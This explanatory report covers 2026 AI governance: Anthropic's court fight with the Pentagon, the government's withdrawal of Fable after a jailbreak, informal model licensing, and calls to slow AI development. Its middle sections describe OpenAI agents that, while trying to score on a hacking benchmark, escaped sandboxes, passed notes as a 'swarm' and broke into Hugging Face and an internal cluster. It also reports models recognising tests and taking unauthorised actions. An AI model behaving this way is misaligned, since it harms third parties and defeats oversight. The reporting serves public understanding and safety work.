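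Lin suspended the government's measures in March with a preliminary injunction, which holds until the court decides the case. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Each new version must pass the Pentagon's own tests before anyone uses it.

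By the summer the government's lawyers had changed their argument, saying that the real danger was a future update that Anthropic might have "poisoned". They conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, so their remaining argument was that they could not trust the company. In his memo, Michael had counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, in violation of the First Amendment. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

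But she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, ruled against Anthropic on its claims against several agencies, and stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act, upholding the designation in September. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation during the case, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against court supervision of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the September decision as a victory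 for Trump and the Pentagon.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that they did not matter. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and he counted that as manipulating the product. The lack of a remote off switch did not change his conclusion, because the military needs new versions and cannot use AI "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying Hegseth and being designated a threat.

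Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the Pentagon could exclude any of them under the majority's definition.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. The rulings conflict on free speech, because Katsas found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on AI regulation. The ultimatum supports Katsas's finding, since Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing. Michael's complaint about the press and Hegseth's post, which attacked the company's philosophy at length, support Lin's. Both motives may have played a part. The ban on all business with defence contractors is harder to explain as a contract dispute, because it covered work unrelated to the military.

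Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The company has now asked all the circuit's active judges to reconsider the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse argued on 20 November that they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

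### Mythos and the June testing order

The government wanted Anthropic's newest model even as its lawyers called the company a threat. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, which was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public and offered it to selected organisations for defensive use. Amodei held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. Lin treated this as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

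Mythos also changed the administration's policy. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) observed that by early May, 15 months after Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The White House planned for companies to show the government their strongest models before release.

Trump had invited technology executives to the Oval Office to see him sign the order, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. The legal publication Lawfare reported that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and other technology leaders had called to object. The most prominent complaint about the draft was that it would slow American companies in the race with China. Some critics also feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system.

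Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump quietly signed a weaker version that cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The National Security Agency uses secret capability tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A developer can then give the government up to 30 days with the model before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the full delay can be longer, because general release usually comes after the partners have had the model.

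The order rules out any mandatory licence or pre-release approval. The legal website Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose one without authority from Congress. Amodei welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but wanted a law that went further. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine every sufficiently large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism.

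### 9 to 12 June: from Fable's release to its withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology that anyone could use. Fable had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic said its own staff, the American and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

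Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger AI-powered cyberattacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, not just Anthropic's.

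On Friday 12 June officials contacted Amodei and Anthropic and demanded that the company fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that anyone considered Fable a security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received the government's written directive, which barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Late that night, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

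Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had shown the company only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company also said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that no company can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

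That account comes from the company with the most to lose, and the directive gave no details of the threat that might confirm or refute it. There was also a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and its assurances about Fable depended on safeguards that another company's researchers had bypassed within days. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of Trump, said the intervention may have been legitimate.

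But officials acted only against Anthropic, although Jassy had warned them about all the AI companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary on the shutdown, suggested that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic by other means. The events of the previous four months make that suspicion understandable but do not prove it. OpenAI also came under pressure later that month.

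### How export controls can take a model off the market

The Commerce Department's directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Under the "deemed exports" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the person is in the United States. The department never ordered Anthropic to stop serving Americans, and because of this rule it did not need to.

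To keep Fable running for Americans only, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user, which an email address and a credit card do not reveal. Many people also use a model through another company's product. A bank might build Fable into a program that thousands of its staff use, some of them foreign, and every request would reach Anthropic from the same corporate account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that automated agents and internal tools could break the rule in this way without anyone logging in. With hundreds of millions of users and 90 minutes to act, Anthropic's only sure way to comply was to shut everyone out.

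The law firm called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Using export controls also avoided the obstacle that Just Security had identified, because the executive branch already had authority over exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 shields most decisions made under it from the usual kinds of court challenge. A company can still sue over constitutional violations, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, but a case takes months, and the company's product is off the market in the meantime.

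### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, which it had planned to open to everyone. On 26 June Altman announced the "bad news" that, at the government's request, the model would go first to a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. The company said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported. RANE warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their own models, the same argument Trump usually made against regulation.

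Anthropic's models came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The administration made a request of OpenAI before its launch, which left the company time to adjust, but gave Anthropic a deadline after its product was in use. Anthropic's worse relations with the administration could explain the difference, but so could the timing, because officials learned of Fable's jailbreak only after the release.

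Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system for AI models. He made the case in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October after his longer article in August. He concedes that no single step created the system, but says officials can now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Companies can refuse to take part, but each of them saw what happened to Anthropic, and Conner calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

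People who usually disagree with Conner's think tank had reached the same view. *What Should Be Done*, a 26 June 2026 blog post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said its writer had called the order a de facto licensing regime as soon as Trump signed it. It said Fable's withdrawal and GPT-5.6's limited launch had since confirmed this. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

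By July, OpenAI was roughly in the position of a business that cannot safely proceed without a licence. It had a finished product, wanted to sell it to the public, and waited 12 days for officials to agree, even though Trump's order expressly disclaims licensing and a company that released a model without asking would break no law. The arrangement lacked the features that make licensing tolerable to the companies subject to it, such as published criteria, a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal. Two episodes in one month are, however, thin evidence of a lasting system.

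Conner fears that a president could use this discretion for political ends. In his example, the White House secretly counts the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and gives it a powerful new model before an election, while denying the model to the Democrats. He wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to define that power, with disclosure, time limits and review by judges. Anthropic took much the same position on the night of the shutdown, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

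### Lutnick's declaration of trust

Personality differences had worsened Anthropic's clash with the White House, and the company repaired relations partly by sending Tom Brown, a co-founder, instead of Amodei. Brown held several conversations with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and was instrumental in the reconciliation, Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick*.

At the start of September, Brown appeared beside Lutnick at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. He praised a post in which Trump had called data centres a source of prosperity, and mentioned Anthropic's support for the administration's pledge to protect households from higher electricity bills.

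In an interview that Axios published on 2 September, Mike Allen asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick replied. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He then confirmed that the answer was yes. The Pentagon was still defending its designation of Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so Lutnick was not describing the whole government's position. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down.

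## How fear of AI catastrophe reached the front pages, July to 11 September

In July, while Anthropic was repairing its relations with the White House, AI agents at its main rival, OpenAI, broke into another company's computers. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It meant most of the agents to work alone, in sandboxes (virtual computers with no internet access).

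OpenAI gave its fullest account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks caused most of the trouble. They got around the barriers, left notes for one another on a shared internal service, and reached the internet to look for the answers. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. To get them, they broke into its servers over several days, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

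Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating in another way. But they had read online that the graders also checked whether an agent had found the answer by the intended route. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

The company published extracts from the agents' written reasoning. Some agents called themselves a "swarm". One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to join, and one of them called the break-in "clearly unethical".

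### The damage, and how the two companies found it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its AI-assisted monitoring detected. On 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI could have known whose agents were responsible, it described the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had told the police. Its staff had used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China.

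They found no tampering with the models and datasets that Hugging Face offers the public. But the agents reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some source code, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). They also broke into an application that a customer was running at Modal, another cloud company, and OpenAI traced four accounts that the agents had used on other services. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

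OpenAI's record on detection is worse. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving notes and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI was not running its software for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's first useful alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

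OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A sceptic can treat it as a security failure with known remedies. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Redwood Research, which investigated alongside METR, attributed the behaviour to the pursuit of a higher score, not a longer-term scheme. Someone more worried would reply that the agents did all this without a scheme, and that the remedies work only if companies remember to apply them.

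### Other escapes, a staff letter and two pauses

News coverage soon connected the attack with other episodes. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the day before its admission about Hugging Face, OpenAI had described pausing an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In late July Anthropic reported two incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model kept assuming it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was on the live internet.

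On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Willison (2026) quotes a count of 1,324 signatories by early August.

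The signatories wanted Washington to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to confirm that everyone was doing it. Many later accounts suggested that the signatories had asked for more. The website of KEYT, a Californian television station, for example, described the letter as urging the government to regulate AI and slow it down.

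Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman had called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and had said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development while society adapted.

On 18 August OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

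Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had also paused some training for several weeks. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's conduct supported his argument. On 28 August, ten days after announcing its pause, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

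### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI was improving faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of 2030. Coxon was 27 and fairly junior. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, though some reports called him a safety researcher.

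He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Nolan (2026) reported his criticisms in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

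Coxon relied mostly on what he had heard and what he expected. He said executives and senior researchers privately admitted to fears that they toned down for the press. He told Curi and Caputo that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to trust the results. He also thought a company under pressure to race would end up cutting corners, but he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far.

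Two journalists objected that Coxon had offered nothing to act on. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" without proof of any specific negligence, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he was not blowing the whistle on either company, as Forlini reported. The criticism is fair where Coxon accuses the companies of irresponsibility. But his best-known claim was about what AI developers believe, and the best evidence for that would be other developers saying the same.

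Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

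These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere, at least among people who work on safety, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to take safety jobs.

Critics also suspected that the companies were exaggerating how powerful their products were in order to raise their valuations. Coxon had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing if its valuation rose. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to increase the stake's value.

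### What a 10% chance of extinction means

Headlines tended to merge different claims by Coxon and Hubinger. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by 2030 but gave no probability, while Hubinger gave one for the period to 2036.

A probability of this kind measures how strongly someone believes something. Anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance should think it as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. A weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain is also a degree of belief, but if the forecaster gives it on fifty days in a year, anyone can check whether it rained on about five of them. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because humanity can go extinct only once and nobody would be left to do the checking.

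Survival would not be strong evidence either. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The chance that everyone is still alive in 2036 would be 90% if the risk is 10%, and 99.9% if it is 0.1%. If everyone does survive, then by Bayes' rule the person's confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%.

Asking more experts does not solve the problem. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, Nolan notes, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about humans losing control of AI. The two answers make little sense together, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The survey also set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the matching survey figure.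 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. His view is also an expert judgement that nobody can check.

People can more easily test the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as whether AI speeds up its own development or whether models keep escaping from tests. The events of July should have raised most people's estimates somewhat. Governments do not have to wait for an exact number before setting policy. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is ten times too high still puts the chance of everyone dying within ten years at 1%, a risk no government would accept from a power station.

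### Why this warning spread

More eminent people had said much the same before, but their posts drew far fewer views. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's had more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. Lichtenberg at one point treats such figures as a count of accounts, but X counts a view each time it shows someone the post, so fewer people saw each post than its view count suggests.

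Coxon told Wired that the reaction was "a question of timing" after the recent escapes, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Kahn also put the incidents first. Leike and Sharma had warned of something hypothetical, whereas Coxon's readers could look up a real break-in and read what the agents had written during it. But the staff letter, which had far more famous names on it, appeared only a week after OpenAI's admission and caused much less of a stir. The incidents probably helped a great deal but weren't enough on their own. It may also have mattered that the letter was about governance tools and Coxon's post was about being killed.

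Kahn also suggested that people could more easily imagine an AI agent going wrong because they had begun using agents themselves. This is plausible, but he offered no figures. A survey comparing the fears of people who use agents with those of people who don't would help test it.

He also pointed to the companies' coming share sales. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing that could value it at almost $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own. The planned listings gave business reporters a good reason to cover a resignation they might otherwise have ignored. They are less likely to explain why the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

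Lichtenberg put more weight on the backlash against data centres, which most Americans by then opposed having near their homes. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to restrict construction. People already angry with AI companies over their electricity bills might well listen to an insider who called those companies reckless. Sharma's post fits this explanation only loosely. It came out in February, just as opinion was turning, and drew less attention than Leike's had two years earlier.

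Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger confirmed it, according to KEYT. A departing employee's complaint is easy to dismiss, but Hubinger was in charge of the problem at Anthropic, and he publicly agreed that the company had no plan. Coxon had also given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and a round of interviews followed.

Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and repeat it, so others hear it more. Chance events, such as which popular account shares a post first, can start a cascade. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he is right. Any ranking of the causes is partly guesswork, because nobody can rerun that week without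 Hubinger's reply or the Hugging Face attack.

### The "psyop" theory

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his co-hosts on the podcast "All-In" suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", a military term for an operation to manipulate what people believe. They linked it to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). They presumably meant that a panic eight weeks before the midterms would hurt Republicans, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, which charge for their best models, would gain from rules that made it harder for others to give models away.

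In Basu's account, the case rested on timing and motive. Sacks also counted former Biden officials among the well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he had been attacking since 2025. Some of this is true. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, conceded in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that many well-funded groups were trying to get their message about AI risk to the public. The newspaper exclusive shows that Coxon also planned his publicity. But people who resign in protest often call a newspaper first, and Basu mentions no message, payment or instruction showing that anyone directed Coxon or the colleagues who agreed with him.

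Other facts fit the theory badly. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was awkward publicity for a company that hoped to sell shares within weeks. Hugging Face, one of the main platforms for open-source AI, had reported the attack to the police without knowing that OpenAI was responsible. Delangue concluded from the attack that safety required "broad access to AI for every defender", nearly the opposite of what anyone plotting against open models would need him to say.

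Johnston countered that industry insiders, who had their own interest in avoiding regulation, were promoting the attacks on people who warned about AI. Either side may be right about the other's financial interests, but the agents did break into Hugging Face, whoever later paid to publicise it. By 10 September, reporters were asking Trump about human extinction, and he said he had no concerns about it.

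## AI company heads ask for slower development, 12 and 13 September

At 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". By 7 p.m. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had each endorsed it in some form. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Saturday might go down as the day AI changed. But the endorsements differed a good deal, and Anthropic could take only the first of Amodei's three steps on its own.

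### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei opened with his hopes for AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He wrote that Anthropic had always looked for a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian states and building it recklessly. But over the previous few months, he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

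His first reason was recursive self-improvement. If the time between a company's models falls from a year to three months, its researchers have a quarter of the time to find out what is wrong with one model before the next arrives. AI can speed up safety research too, so the argument depends on capabilities gaining more from automation than safety does. That is plausible, because it is easier to measure whether a model writes better code than whether it is trustworthy.

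The second reason was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei thought people could too easily dismiss it because the damage was small or because it was one company's failure. He wanted all frontier companies to act as if it had happened to them. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei was warning about what a swarm might be able to do between March and September 2027, and did not predict that one would do it. His warning assumes that models keep improving at the summer's pace and that they misbehave about as much as OpenAI's did. The second assumption is open to doubt, since OpenAI had found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT made its models far less likely to attack infrastructure. Amodei also called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" attacking targets unrelated to their task, but some agents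 refused to join in, and the others were trying to get the answers to their test. These corrections weaken his description more than his argument, because a swarm can still do great damage even if a few of its agents refuse to take part.

### Step one: evaluators inside the companies

The first step is for each frontier company to host embedded evaluators from an outside group such as METR. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

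Outside testers often see only a finished model, shortly before its release. Embedded evaluators would also look at how a company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, an evaluator at OpenAI might have noticed that the company was not running its monitoring software on the hacking tests, which nobody could have learned by examining a finished model. Evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because outsiders need to see a company's work to check whether it is keeping a promise to develop AI more slowly.

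Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. In November, he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

Karpf doubts that the evaluators can be independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before it collapsed in 2001. He considers bank supervisors different because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR understaffed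 and points out that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution similarly told Huamani and Chan that independent audits remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies make firm, public commitments.

A law could meet most of these objections by deciding who pays the evaluators, stopping them from taking jobs at companies they have recently inspected, and punishing companies that shut them out. Amodei asked for a legal requirement, so Karpf goes too far when he describes Amodei as wanting the industry to regulate itself. But in September Anthropic was offering access that it could later withdraw.

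### Step two: a speed limit among competitors

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Anthropic could not do this without its rivals' agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require the government's support.

An agreement among AI companies to slow development could violate antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic may delay its next model for any reason if it makes that decision alone.

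Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement between competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by saying that competition itself is dangerous. An earlier case involved delaying a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The industry had presented the arrangement as cooperation against smog. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

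Antitrust law usually allows companies to warn one another about a security flaw or develop a common safety test, because they remain free to compete on everything else. An agreement not to train models above a certain size, or not to release them before a certain date, might need an exemption. Congress has already created a limited exemption in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve some agreements between competitors for national defence and protects the participants from antitrust suits. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but slowing AI down would be a much less obvious use.

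Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed an exemption. He said that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest of his own, because Cohere competes with those companies and would probably not have helped write the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before working on safety.

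The companies would need no exemption if Congress limited the speed of AI development by law. They would each follow the law without having to agree with one another, as carmakers do when they install required emissions equipment. An exemption is useful mainly if Congress is too slow or too divided to set the limit. It would carry less risk if it expired after a fixed period and covered only meetings that government officials attended, since executives who meet to discuss delays could also discuss prices.

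### Step three: an agreement with China

The third step is for governments. Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify that the other side complies. Anthropic can lobby for this but cannot sign a treaty. Huamani and Chan list the four levels of agreement he described, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
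2. Testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. Substantial limits on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause.

Amodei thought countries would give up little by accepting the third. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, which limited the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other.

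Amodei wrote that, without China, democracies could use the second step to slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead were nine months, American companies could use up to nine months for safety work before an unrestrained Chinese project caught up. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, which would require a longer lead or an agreement with China. This is one reason he also favours export controls on chips.

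In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) saw a contradiction in asking China to slow down while trying to stop it from catching up. The two aims are compatible if both countries slow down by the same amount, but China has less reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that coordination on this scale was "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggested governments could instead hold companies responsible for the risks of their technology and limit data centres' access to electricity and water.

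### What the others endorsed

Altman went furthest, agreeing with Amodei about pacing in a post at 12:30 p.m. (reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He later explained that AI would still advance rapidly, but more slowly than it could, because monitoring and safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. He thought they were worth it and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination.

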